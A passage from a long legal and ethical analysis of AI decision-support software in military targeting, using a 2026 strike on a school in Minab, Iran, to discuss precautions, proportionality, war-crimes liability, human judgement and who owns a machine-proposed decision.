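| Civilian presumption, Articles 50(1) and 52(3) | In case of doubt, treat a person or a normally civilian object as civilian | Evidence for or against civilian status | Decide whether doubt remains |
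| Proportionality, Article 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive | An estimate of the harm | Judge whether it is excessive |
| Cancellation, Article 57(2)(b) | Call off an attack if the target proves not to be military or the harm excessive | A warning that something has changed | Stop the attack |

The United States was slowest to accept the presumption of civilian status. Until its 2023 revision, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* stated that this presumption was not customary law. Under the revised manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

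The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, argues that software cannot fulfil any of these duties for its users. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must decide whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that decision. The protocol does not specify how to verify a target, and officers have long relied on radar and aerial photographs that they could not check personally. So relying on a machine is not in itself a breach, but it becomes one if officers could feasibly have checked more and did not.

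The ICRC's example of a breach is attacking solely because of the software's output, without considering the other information reasonably available. The analyst with 90 seconds per building comes close to this because she has no time to open last month's images. The people who designed her job may therefore share responsibility for any breach.

### What is feasible when software saves time

Many states understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including military ones. These circumstances include the time and staff available, so software that saves time can change what the law requires.

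Faster software should raise the standard of verification because it frees time for checking. Suppose a staff used to need 2,000 hours to assemble 1,000 proposed targets and now needs 200. That saves 108 minutes per target. Spending an hour per target comparing recent and older images of the building would have added 50% to the old workload, but now fits within the time saved.

The staff could instead spend the 1,800 hours assembling another 9,000 proposals, leaving no time for the extra check on any of them. A commander might then say that checking was not feasible. This argument is good when the enemy sets the pace, for example when a missile launcher is about to fire, but much weaker when the attacker chose both the date of the attack and the number of targets. Rona calls the large number of targets at the start of the Iran campaign a strategic choice. A defender of that choice could answer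 that striking quickly protected American forces from retaliation, a legitimate military consideration, but that would hardly explain why a fixed building of little military importance could not wait.

Just Security argues that target data must at least be reasonably current. It says relying on a years-old file is hard to reconcile with doing "everything feasible" when the target is immobile, the attacker can observe the area, and unclassified satellite images show that the site has changed.

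The duty can also apply to the people who set up the software. In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), the legal researcher Marta Bo explains that planners can choose which data sets a targeting platform uses, and that the platform can flag old data and prompt further checks. She argues that if the platform used outdated data at Minab, the failure to configure it properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. She wrote this in March, before Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had recommended the school. CNN later reported alerts about old intelligence, which suggests that a flagging function was working somewhere in the system. If so, configuration may have mattered less than the decision to go ahead despite the alerts.

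The duty may sometimes require officers to use software. The ICRC has recommended that forces fighting in cities consult public online sources to find out where civilians are, and it expects AI tools to help gather this information. If a program can compare 1,000 targets with public maps in minutes, a commander would struggle to argue that the comparison was not feasible. The ICRC does not say that the duty requires software, but it asks states to consider designing such tools specifically to protect civilians.

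### Whether a confidence score settles doubt

The protocol does not specify how certain an officer must be before doubt ends. A score of 91 percent cannot settle whether doubt remains, because it reflects only the information the software used, which may leave out a good reason for doubt, such as the age of the depot's record.

The presumption also differs from an expected-value calculation. With the commander's values, a strike was better than leaving the building alone if the chance of a depot was above 80 percent. If he raised the value of destroying a real depot from 100 points to 1,000, that threshold would fall to about 29 percent, and the calculation would favour bombing a building that was probably a workshop. Under the protocol, greater military value does not make up for doubt about whether a target is military at all. Military value counts only later, when the commander weighs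 it against the expected civilian harm of attacking a military target.

The presumption protects objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as schools, but only if someone has a doubt, a weakness that the Minab strike exposed. Just Security notes that a working primary school is not an ambiguous case. However, the military's records reportedly showed an IRGC facility, and an officer who trusted that label would have had no doubt to resolve. The ICRC recommends that software show users how old its data is and how much weight it gives each source, and let them challenge the result. This would give officers more reasons to doubt a wrong label, though they would still need time to investigate.

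### Why proportionality resists calculation

Expected civilian harm and expected military advantage have no common unit. Suppose software estimates that each of two strikes would kill four civilians. One would destroy a truck that the enemy can replace tomorrow, and the other a missile aimed at a crowded city. A commander could reasonably approve the second strike and reject the first. The Red Cross commentary on the protocol accepts that weighing harm against advantage leaves commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement, which they must use with common sense and in good faith.

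A commander who puts numbers on the outcomes in advance, as DeWees and his co-authors proposed, still makes this judgement, but does so before knowing the details of the particular attack.

Some legal scholars fear that quantified tools will gradually replace human judgement. Their main example is the American "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". If an attack was expected to kill more civilians than this number, a more senior officer had to approve it. The cut-off was reportedly 30 during the invasion of Iraq. It was never meant to define what was lawful. A strike expected to kill 29 civilians would not have needed the senior officer's approval even if it would destroy only one replaceable truck, although those deaths would almost certainly be excessive. By 2018 the Pentagon had dropped the cut-off from its doctrine.

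These scholars argue that such a number leads officers to treat harm below it as acceptable. It can also reverse the order of the legal steps. Officers should first look for ways to avoid civilian harm, such as using a smaller weapon or striking later, and then weigh only the harm that remains. If a certain number of deaths seems permissible from the start, they have less reason to look. Estimates also tend to omit what is hard to count, such as secondary explosions, displacement and lost livelihoods.

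AI could make these problems worse by producing estimates faster than a commander can examine them. Commanders who routinely accept its estimates may also lose the ability to assess harm themselves. They would then be worse at comparing the harm they expected with the harm a strike caused, which they need to do to take better precautions next time.

Experiments on anchoring make this argument plausible, but it includes no measurements of proportionality decisions made with and without such tools. Cut-offs can also protect civilians. If the cut-off is zero, for example, every attack expected to kill even one civilian needs senior approval.

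In the main reply to these critics, the ICRC says that careful use of AI can provide a fuller analysis and reduce the risk to civilians. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, as one source among several. Software can also help staff choose a less destructive weapon, and it could track where civilians are or recognise the emblems that mark protected sites. These uses all help to establish facts. A commander can use an estimate that a building holds 40 people, but she still has to judge whether killing them would be excessive.

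Better estimates of this kind might not have saved the school unless someone had first discovered that it was a school. Officers who believed it was an unoccupied military building could have expected almost no civilian harm, as Just Security points out. Rona considers proportionality irrelevant to the case because the attackers' mistake meant they foresaw no civilian harm to weigh against the military advantage they expected.

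### Honest mistakes and the reasonable commander

An armed force can break these rules without anyone committing a war crime. Rona's example is the duty to let prisoners of war have musical instruments, which no war crimes law appears to enforce with criminal penalties.

Lawyers usually assess a commander's decision by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information reasonably available at the time, which keeps them from judging with hindsight. The commander who approved the Minab strike may never have had a chance to see the analyst's 2019 note. But the armed force as a whole had the information, and the satellite images were public. The commander may have acted reasonably on an inadequate file while the institution failed to do everything feasible.

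Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaches the rule of distinction. Just Security regards the duty as objective, so an attack on a school breaks the rule whatever the attacker believed the building to be. It adds that the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is military as compliance. Rona doubts that the attackers breached the rule if they honestly mistook the school for part of the base.

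They agree, however, that the duty to take precautions was probably breached, and Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Lawfare adds that failing to keep no-strike lists up to date could also violate the law. A breach of the duty to take precautions is the best-supported legal finding about Minab because it does not depend on what any particular officer believed.

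According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the UN mission found that two weapons hit the school a short time apart. The second struck the upper floor, where children had moved. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target between the impacts or whether the military had set all the strikes in advance. The duty to cancel an attack offers little protection if nobody is watching or nobody can stop the next missile.

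### Intent and knowledge

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses the accused if it means they lacked the required intent or knowledge. An officer who honestly believed the school was a naval building therefore did not intentionally attack a school, even if the belief was careless.

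Failing to take precautions is not a separate crime under the ICC statute. Rona, who helped draft the statute's detailed definitions of crimes while working for the ICRC, writes that the drafters left it out deliberately because they thought the standard too vague for criminal punishment. The ICC also lacks jurisdiction over the Minab strike, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court. But the statute's definitions still influence how other countries understand war crimes.

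American law offers two further routes to prosecution. Just Security considers Article 92 of the US military code the more realistic one. It punishes dereliction of duty, which a service member commits by failing, even through negligence, to perform a duty that they knew or should have known about. Prosecutors would have to prove that a particular person had a duty to check or update the data and culpably failed to do it, but not that the person meant to hit a school.

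Rona prefers the US War Crimes Act, which incorporates a 1907 treaty rule requiring attackers to take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. The rule does not mention schools, but Rona argues that it can cover them and that failing to take precautions can therefore be a war crime under American law. This reading is less secure than relying on Article 92, partly because the Act excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks. But Rona sees no time limit on prosecution when a war crime causes death, so a future administration could bring charges.

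### The dispute over recklessness

A person is negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed, and reckless if they knowingly take a serious risk without justification. Many national legal systems treat recklessness as a form of criminal fault, but the usual reading of Article 30 of the Rome Statute excludes it. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view under customary law. In its 2003 trial judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, it held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly.

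The UN fact-finding mission also judged the attack reckless. In September it found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States had "acted wilfully", with "the requisite mental element of recklessness". The mission described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence". For the report, which also covers Iran's own abuses, investigators interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, videos and munitions.

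The mission did not have the American evidence. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and received no reply. Its standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a criminal court needs. The finding attributes recklessness to the United States, whereas a prosecutor would have to show what a particular person knew.

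The choice of crime is also open to question. The mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact". Lawyers normally call an attack indiscriminate when the attacker does not aim at a specific military objective, or uses a weapon that cannot be aimed at one. Rona had written in March that the charge usually applies to attackers who are indifferent to what they hit. A precise missile fired at a chosen building does not obviously fit that description, though one could argue that an attacker who doesn't care whether the building is military is also indifferent to what they hit.

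Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the mission had found a different crime in Israel's air strike on Tehran's Evin prison, that of intentionally directing attacks against a civilian object. The attackers in Minab apparently believed they were aiming at a naval facility, which may explain why the mission did not find the same crime there.

*The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects the mission's reasoning, although its author has no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran all committed war crimes in the conflict. Rona returned to the case that month in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), which argues that the mission could have said more to make its argument convincing.

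Bo had made the case for criminal liability in March. She accepts that a failure to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that gross failures can be evidence of intent or recklessness. She thinks the failures at Minab were so obvious that it would be hard to deny that the staff at least consciously accepted the risk. The evidence available at the time did not support that conclusion, because an obvious failure shows what careful officers would have discovered but does not show that these officers suspected anything.

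CNN's July report that senior officials were warned about old intelligence is better evidence of recklessness, because it concerns what people knew. But a warning that a target list is old is less specific than a warning that it may contain a school. A prosecutor would need to know what the messages contained, who read them and whether any specifically mentioned this site.

A commander who orders strikes on 1,000 targets from a list that is 99 percent precise can expect about ten of them to be wrong, without knowing which. He knows that he will almost certainly hit some civilian buildings, though he does not intend to attack any particular one. Criminal law usually examines the accused's state of mind about a particular attack, so the commander's knowledge of the error rate looks more like recklessness than intent. Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime will therefore matter more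 as armed forces measure the precision of their lists.

### Commanders and states

Command responsibility makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if he knew or, in the circumstances, should have known of the crimes. Just Security describes a test that is harder for prosecutors to meet, under which the commander must have known or consciously disregarded clear information. The statute applies that test to civilian superiors. Under either test, a subordinate must first have committed a crime. Analysts who made an honest mistake did not commit one, and software cannot. A prosecutor would then have to rely on what the commander personally did, such as ignoring a warning.

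Rona expects the people who set the policies behind the strike to be more open to prosecution than those who carried it out. A junior service member who follows orders is normally liable only if they knew the orders were unlawful or the orders were manifestly unlawful, such as an order to torture prisoners. A cruise missile crew with a set of coordinates would rarely meet either condition. Senior officials could be liable if they knew or should have known that their policies would lead to unlawful deaths. Someone would have to prove that the policies caused the deaths, for example that looser rules of engagement led to the strike on the school.

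A state is responsible for a violation whether or not any individual is found guilty. Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz's Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* explains that a violation by American forces is an "internationally wrongful act" for which the United States is responsible. According to Human Rights Watch, a responsible government must make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. It must also investigate violations by its own forces and prosecute war crimes where appropriate. A credible allegation is enough to trigger the duty to investigate, even if the United States has not admitted a violation. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission called for full compensation for the victims.

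For the families in Minab, state responsibility is a more direct basis for a claim than criminal law, because they would not have to prove what an unidentified officer was thinking. But a body with jurisdiction would have to hear the claim, and Rona considers both state and criminal accountability unlikely for now.

### Legal review before the software is used

Article 36 of the protocol requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention decision support. Even if Maven is not a weapon, software that affects which buildings a force attacks may be part of a method of warfare.

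The ICRC argues that states must review decision support systems that form part of a weapon or of the process for using one. That would cover a system like Maven when it proposes targets and pairs them with aircraft. For the wider group of systems involved in decisions to use force or detain people, the ICRC says only that states should consider a review, at least as a matter of policy or good practice. This weaker wording suggests that even the ICRC does not regard every such review as a settled legal obligation.

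A review of decision-support software would also have to cover how people use it. The ICRC wants reviewers to consider automation bias, since software that is safe when users have an afternoon to review each target may be unsafe when they have 90 seconds. It also wants a new review whenever the software's use changes or a modification alters its effects. Adding a language model to Maven would probably qualify. Lowering the threshold for a target list might also qualify, because it changes who is on the list, but officers could do it in a moment without thinking of it as a modification.

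Even a thorough review can show only that lawful use is possible. The person who approves a particular strike would still have a duty to verify the target.

### How exposure shifts as the human part shrinks

| Who | Main legal exposure | Effect of a smaller human part |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst who reviews proposals | Dereliction of duty, if a service member | Intent becomes harder to prove, and an impossible workload may excuse a missed check |
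| Commander who approves | Dereliction, or a war crime if the mental element is present | More depends on which warnings and error rates the commander knew about |
| People who set up data and thresholds | Breach of precautions, or dereliction if they are service members | They influence more strikes but know less about each one |
| Officials who set the pace and rules | Possible criminal liability for policies that lead to violations | They become more exposed, if a prosecutor can prove the causal link |
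| The state | Responsibility for every breach, and reparation | It stays fully responsible, and faster targeting can mean more breaches |

The analyst's position changes most. If she spends an afternoon on the file, sees the timber and still writes "depot", an investigator can ask her why. If she approves the proposal after 90 seconds, she probably knew nothing that would make her guilty of a war crime. She may have neglected a duty to check, but she could say that her superiors gave her 40 proposals an hour. Investigators would then have to look at those superiors, or at whoever decided that 90 seconds was enough. Some of these people may be civilians, and according to Just Security, Article 92 does not apply to civilians.

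This arrangement can reward ignorance, because an officer who never opens the file is harder to convict of an intentional crime than one who reads it and sees a playground. Deliberately avoiding the truth could be evidence of recklessness, but a prosecutor would have to show that the officer suspected something. Rona warns that people who don't expect to answer for mistakes have less reason to prevent them, and he counts the spreading of responsibility as a risk in itself.

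Bo adds that AI systems can make such cases harder to prove, because investigators may not be able to reconstruct why the software recommended a target. She suggests keeping better logs of how people and software reached a decision. Such logs could also protect an analyst whose superiors ignored a doubt she raised.

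## Whether a person must decide even if the machine is more accurate

The law makes people responsible for verifying a target, but it does not settle whether a person should decide when software would make fewer mistakes. The question is partly hypothetical, since no published comparison shows that Maven or Lavender makes fewer mistakes than people. Several of the main objections to letting software decide would apply even if one did.

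### The argument from outcomes

The case for following the machine has four steps:

1. In choosing targets, sparing civilians matters most.
2. A tool that makes fewer mistakes spares more civilians.
3. A commander should therefore follow the tool when it conflicts with her own judgement.
4. If she refuses, she accepts deaths that she could have avoided, which may be wrong.

In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson argues that commanders "have a duty to comply" with an AI's recommendations if their military knows that these achieve its objectives better and with less risk to its personnel and to civilians. He compares commanders with patients. A patient may reject an AI's treatment plan because nobody can explain it, even if that lowers her chance of recovery, since the risk is her own. A commander puts other people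 at risk, so she may not accept worse results for the sake of an explanation.

Filler adds in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that refusing such a tool can also leave a commander with "dirty hands", the philosophers' phrase for the guilt that remains after a leader does harm to prevent something worse. Abstaining does not make her innocent if she picks a less discriminating human process over a more precise and tightly constrained AI one. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help militaries improve their record on civilian casualties, though she wants humans to remain accountable.

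Sparing civilians matters a great deal, but it also matters who bears the risk. Simpson holds that a force may not use autonomous weapons to protect its own soldiers by endangering people who are not liable to attack. Risk can also move from some civilians to others. Suppose analysts' mistakes would kill 50 people in each of two towns, while the software's would kill 10 in the first town and 70 in the second. Using the software in both towns would mean 20 fewer deaths overall but 20 more in the second town. The force should use the software in the first town and analysts in the second, which would reduce the total to 60.

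Fewer mistakes per strike save lives only if the number of strikes does not grow too much. Defenders can treat accuracy and volume as separate decisions and accept a larger total if each additional strike is worth its risk, but that condition is harder to meet further down a list, where targets are usually less valuable. The same 8 percent chance of hitting a harmless building may be acceptable for the first target, a missile launcher, and unacceptable for the five-thousandth, a storage shed. A force that adopts a tool for its speed therefore cannot defend it on accuracy alone. The Conversation points out that earlier promises of more precise air strikes did not prevent a high civilian toll in the war on terror.

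The argument is weakest where it concludes that a person should follow the software because it is more accurate. An analyst who is less accurate than the software can still catch many of its errors if she judges independently. Suppose she is right 75 percent of the time, and the software has proposed 1,000 targets as depots and is wrong about 100 of them. The table uses the commander's values from the earlier depot example, 100 points for destroying a depot and −400 for killing the people in a workshop.

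| Policy | Depots destroyed | Harmless buildings hit | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike everything the software proposes | 900 | 100 | 50,000 |
| Strike only what the analyst also accepts | 675 | 25 | 57,500 |

Giving the person a veto produces the better result, even though she is less accurate than the software. This would no longer be true if hitting a workshop were less than three times as bad as destroying a depot is good, or if she and the software tended to make the same mistakes.

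In *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, Chapa distinguishes judging a decision by the evidence available at the time from judging it by what happened. Judged by the evidence, a commander can be right to follow a tool with a good record even when the tool turns out to be wrong. However, a record is an average over many cases, and evidence about the particular target, such as timber stacked in a building's yard, can outweigh it.

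Simpson's duty to comply concerns plans of action and fits target lists less well. He models it on a 2016 game of Go between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a mistake to expert commentators, and the program calculated only a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, but later commentary treated it as the move that won the game. A commander who receives an equally surprising plan can judge it only by the system's general reliability, because the plan looks wrong by ordinary military principles. But she can often check facts about a proposed target, such as whether a building is currently a school, and she has reason to do so when the system's answer is surprising.

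The argument therefore supports using an accurate tool more strongly than it supports deferring to one. If a commander knows that software would reduce the number of wrong targets in 1,000 strikes from 200 to 80, and bans it anyway, she must justify 120 additional mistakes. She can avoid most of that criticism by using the software and keeping a veto. Filler would also object to her deferring to the software, and treats trusting an algorithm without questioning it as no better than ordering fire on an unverified report.

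### Dignity

Others argue that a machine should not make the decision even if it would decide well. Peter Asaro wrote in 2012 that morality, dignity, justice and law rule out "an automated system making the decision to take a human life", and called for a ban on autonomous weapons. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) summarises the underlying idea that a responsible human being must make any decision to kill. In Filler's account of this view, even war presupposes a relationship between people. On this view, it is tragic to be killed by another person, but it is an indignity to be processed as a data point and then killed by an algorithm.

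The campaign group Article 36 also applies this concern to decision support. It wants rules that prevent AI-driven systems from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions and recognise people's right to refuse to have their personal data fed into such systems.

The usual reply is that war has long been impersonal. Gunners shell positions without knowing who is there, and bomber crews never see the people below. Human analysts also put people on target lists because of a phone number or a pattern of movement. If impersonal killing violates dignity, then much of modern warfare does so even without software. Those who judge by outcomes add that using a less accurate process does little for the dignity of the people it kills by mistake.

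This reply answers the claim that software introduced impersonal killing, but it works less well against a narrower complaint. A gunner who shells a trench makes no claim about any individual in it, whereas a target list labels a particular man a fighter or a particular building a depot. The man can reasonably object if nobody considered whether the label was correct before acting on it. But he could make the same objection to a list that analysts compiled mechanically, or to an officer who spent 20 seconds on his file. On this reading, dignity requires a person to consider his case, but software may still propose him as a target.

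The philosopher Leonard Kahn (2022) offers a looser standard in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and Respect for Human Dignity*. An attack in a just war shows basic respect if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants and minimises incidental harm to them. An autonomous weapon could meet this standard by acting as a responsible combatant would, though Kahn leaves open whether any can. The standard is usable, whereas opponents of autonomous weapons, Kahn notes, have not agreed on what feature makes all of them, and only them, an affront to dignity. But it nearly restates the law of war, and someone who shares Asaro's view would say that it omits the central question of who decides.

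### Moral agency

In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Elke Schwarz draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza to argue that people can take moral responsibility only if they see themselves as moral agents, know enough to act as such, and reach the decision by a process that is their own. She thinks AI-supported targeting weakens these conditions even when a human remains in the decision chain, and cites Project Maven as one example.

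One problem is that the operator sees the target through software, which works on what someone has turned into data. Schwarz notes that chairs and cats are much easier to label than friendship, enmity or culture. The software may also rely on something irrelevant without the operator knowing. In one experiment she cites, a neural network learned to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Another problem is that systems built for speed present a few options and a sense of urgency, which push people to act when they ought to deliberate. Over time, she fears, people lose the skill of making moral decisions because they rarely practise it. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a related worry among pessimists, that soldiers who can blame their technology for mistakes will take less care to avoid them.

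*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) makes a sharper version of the argument about agents built on large language models. Such an agent could decide which sensors to consult, which reports to trust and when to ask a human. Davidovic compares the commander who signs off on its results with a prosecutor who charges an innocent man because a police officer passed on the evidence against him but left out his alibi. The officer's selection explains why the man was charged, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. Davidovic's minimum condition is that human judgement should help explain why one target was struck rather than another. She argues that a final signature does not meet this condition when an agent has chosen the evidence.

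The strongest reply is that commanders have always depended on evidence that others selected. Davidovic's own example involves a human police officer, so the problem with software cannot be filtering alone. Filler adds that people under stress are opaque too, and that an AI system can keep a fuller record of what it considered. In *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood (2026) argues that a person can also exercise control in advance. Someone who sets a thermostat still controls the temperature after leaving the room. Similarly, a commander can make a weapon an extension of her will by limiting where, when and against what it may act.

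Software may even protect moral judgement. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, treat judgement as a finite resource that fatigue and overload use up. They imagine a commander who can handle the present threat but would be overwhelmed if the enemy opened another front. Giving software some of the analysis could preserve her judgement for the decisions that need it most. They still prefer that she use more predictable systems or human subordinates where she can.

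These replies show that delegation need not destroy moral agency, but they depend on conditions that targeting software often fails to meet. Limits set in advance work well when the commander can specify the target beforehand, as with an incoming missile, but "a building that the militia has stopped using" is much harder to specify. Software preserves judgement only if the commander spends the time it saves on judging, which she cannot do if it sends her 40 more proposals an hour.

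### Mercy and context

A soldier may have the right to shoot an enemy and still decide not to. The standard examples are the "naked soldier" cases that the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous. In these cases, a soldier hesitates to shoot a lawful target because he sees the man bathing or enjoying the sunshine and suddenly recognizes a person much like himself. Alexander Leveringhaus, whom Schwarz cites, argues that only humans have this capacity for mercy, pity and empathy.

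Wood and Rebera argue more generally that a targeting system may correctly identify combatants and still miss reasons for not attacking them, because nobody can train it on every circumstance that might matter. In their view, good judgement consists largely in noticing what matters without being told to look for it. They claim only that the system would miss the question of whether killing the bathing soldier is wrong, not that it would be wrong to kill him.

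The technical limit may be overstated. A current model that can describe a photograph would probably notice that a soldier is bathing, particularly if asked for reasons to hold fire. Getting someone to ask is the harder problem, because a force building software to find more targets has little incentive to do so.

The main reply is that people who can show mercy can also take revenge, while software does neither. The Israeli officer B. gave this as his reason for trusting the machine more than a grieving soldier. A soldier spared out of mercy may also kill someone the next day. Nobody has measured how often reviewers spare a lawful target out of mercy or approve a doubtful one out of anger, so neither side can show whether human discretion does more good than harm.

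As a compromise, a force can let a person remove targets from a list but not add any, which allows them to act out of mercy and gives them less chance to act out of revenge. The reviewer would still need to see something that could prompt mercy. A reviewer who has only a label, a picture and 90 seconds would miss what an analyst might see while watching a house on video for three days, such as a man playing with his children.

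### Two identical lists

A thought experiment can isolate the difference it makes when people, rather than software, draw up a target list. Suppose an air force wants to attack 100 buildings. A team of analysts studies the files for weeks, judges each building on the evidence and produces a list. Software searches the same data and produces a list in minutes. The two lists are identical. A commander reads ten of the files behind each list, finds nothing wrong and signs both.

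In this case the software's list matches the analysts', so the air force will hit the same buildings and kill the same people whichever it uses. Someone who cares only about outcomes will see no difference between the two attacks. There may still be a difference between the methods, because if tests show that the software makes fewer mistakes, the commander has a better reason to trust its list.

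For the people in the buildings, the two lists differ in whether anyone considered their case. An analyst judged every building on the first list. On the second, the commander judged only ten, and the other 90 went from search result to approved target without anyone asking whether the claim about them was true. Similarly, if a court convicts one defendant after hearing the evidence and a computer convicts another without a hearing, the second has a complaint that the first does not, even if both are guilty.

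Moral agency also differs, mostly among the people who work below the commander. Each analyst could have objected, left a building off out of mercy or told the commander that a file felt wrong. None of them did, but the opportunity still matters because in other cases someone would have used it. Schwarz notes that an operator who receives an order to kill from a human commander usually knows something about that person's training and biases, and can challenge the order on that basis. A commander who receives a list from analysts she knows can challenge it in the same way, but only if she asks them questions, which the commander in this example did not do.

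The moral difference between the analysts' list and the software's depends on whether the analysts weighed the reasons in each case. If they had only listed every building with two phone connections and regular truck traffic, they would have applied a formula much as software does, and nobody would have considered the cases on either list. A human signature does not guarantee that anyone weighed the reasons.

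It also depends on the commander's check.

| What the commander does | Buildings on the analysts' list that a person judged | Buildings on the software's list that a person judged |
|---|---|---|
| Signs without reading | 100 | 0 |
| Judges 10 files | 100 | 10 |
| Judges all 100 files | 100 | 100 |

A light check that can be defensible for a target list analysts have already judged may not be defensible for a list nobody has judged. If a force replaces its analysts with software but keeps the old approval procedure, it removes most of the human judgement without changing the commander's role.

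### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, find that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill someone directly, while one by a decision support system does harm only if a person acts on it. Wood and Rebera give the example of a system that wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat. A reviewer who looks at the video can see that he has no weapon, but if the same software controls a gun, it may kill him before anyone checks.

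That opportunity is valuable only if the reviewer uses it. Simpson imagines a defensive gun that fires at 1,000 targets in five seconds while an operator holds down a button to give her approval. She is in the loop but cannot judge any of the targets. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons: the refusal may have ethical value, but it suggests that the mere presence of a human authoriser is the central safeguard.

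| Argument | Autonomous weapons | Decision support | Ethical risk as the human part shrinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Applies | Applies | Falls if total harm falls, rises if more strikes or lost vetoes outweigh the gain in accuracy |
| Dignity: no machine may decide to kill | Applies | Applies only if approval is a formality | Rises sharply once nobody really decides |
| Dignity: someone must consider each case | Applies | Applies | Rises with every entry that nobody considers |
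| Moral agency | Applies, though limits set in advance may answer it | Applies, even with a person in the loop | Rises gradually, as people see less and practise less |
| Mercy and context | Applies, since nobody can relent after launch | Applies if reviewers lack time or a view of the target | Rises as reviewers see less, though the risk of revenge falls |

These arguments also carry more weight for some targets than others. The arguments about dignity and mercy don't apply to an incoming missile, so if software shoots down missiles more reliably than a crew, and can tell them from aircraft with people on board, the likely outcomes are a reason to let it act alone. Every argument in the table applies when the target is a man in his family home whom software has identified as a militant, and there is usually time for a person to read his file because he is not about to fire at anyone.

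## Who owns a decision that a machine proposed

Software may pick out a man as a target, select the evidence in his file and label him a militant before a person reads the file and approves an attack on him. She has considered his case, but it is not obvious that the decision is hers. To own the decision, in the sense of standing behind it as her own, she must have judged the reasons for it, have had the power to refuse it, and be able to answer for it to others.

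### What ownership is not

Several people and bodies could claim to own a strike on the supposed militia depot in some other sense, but none of these claims amounts to owning the decision. An intelligence agency owns the database. The officer who listed the building as a depot four years ago helped to cause the strike, although his entry was correct when he made it. The state is liable for reparation if the strike was unlawful. The commander comes closest to owning the decision, since she has formal authority and the order needs her approval, but she could sign without having judged anything.

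In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) separates three questions that people often combine under the word "responsibility". Attributability concerns whose decision it was, meaning whose values it expresses. Answerability concerns who can explain and justify it, and accountability concerns who deserves blame or punishment. Often the same person is the answer to all three, but a manager can take the blame for a decision her employee made. A commander who relied on software she did not understand may be unable to justify a strike and still deserve blame for carelessness.

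### The three conditions

Zeiser illustrates missing access to reasons with Susan, a recruiter who uses software to rank job applicants. She does not know exactly how it weighs experience against education, or how it takes account of her commitment to diversity. If she follows its ranking, her decision reflects value judgements she never endorsed, so it is less hers even if the software got every fact right. Happening to share those judgements would not make the decision more hers, because the agreement would be accidental.

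Zeiser argues that developers make value judgements even when their software only describes the world, because they must decide what it should represent and which data it learns from. A list of suspected fighters also depends on such judgements. An officer who approves a name relies on a threshold that she cannot endorse or reject unless someone tells her about the trade-off behind it.

Schmidt, Baum and colleagues (2022) argue that we can hold a person in the loop responsible for following a system's output only if she has access to the reasons behind it. She can then dispute a fact, such as whether a phone still belongs to the suspect, or accept the fact but deny that it is a reason to suspect him, since civilians in a war also change phones. Schmidt points out in *That wasn't me!* that we can hold recruiters accountable if they understand why a system rejected an applicant and follow its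 recommendation anyway. Current explanation tools provide only part of this access. A heat map can show which part of an image affected the output, but the user still has to work out whether that part was a good reason for the label.

The power to refuse is a separate condition for owning a decision, because a person can understand and share the reasons for an attack that she could not have stopped. A clerk who types out the order may agree with every word of it without owning the decision.

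Accountability for a decision also requires more than a record of how it was made. Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a human to answer for the consequences. People could use a complete log to trace how the carpenter's workshop got onto the target list and still be unable to justify bombing it.

### Whether the reasoning must be one's own

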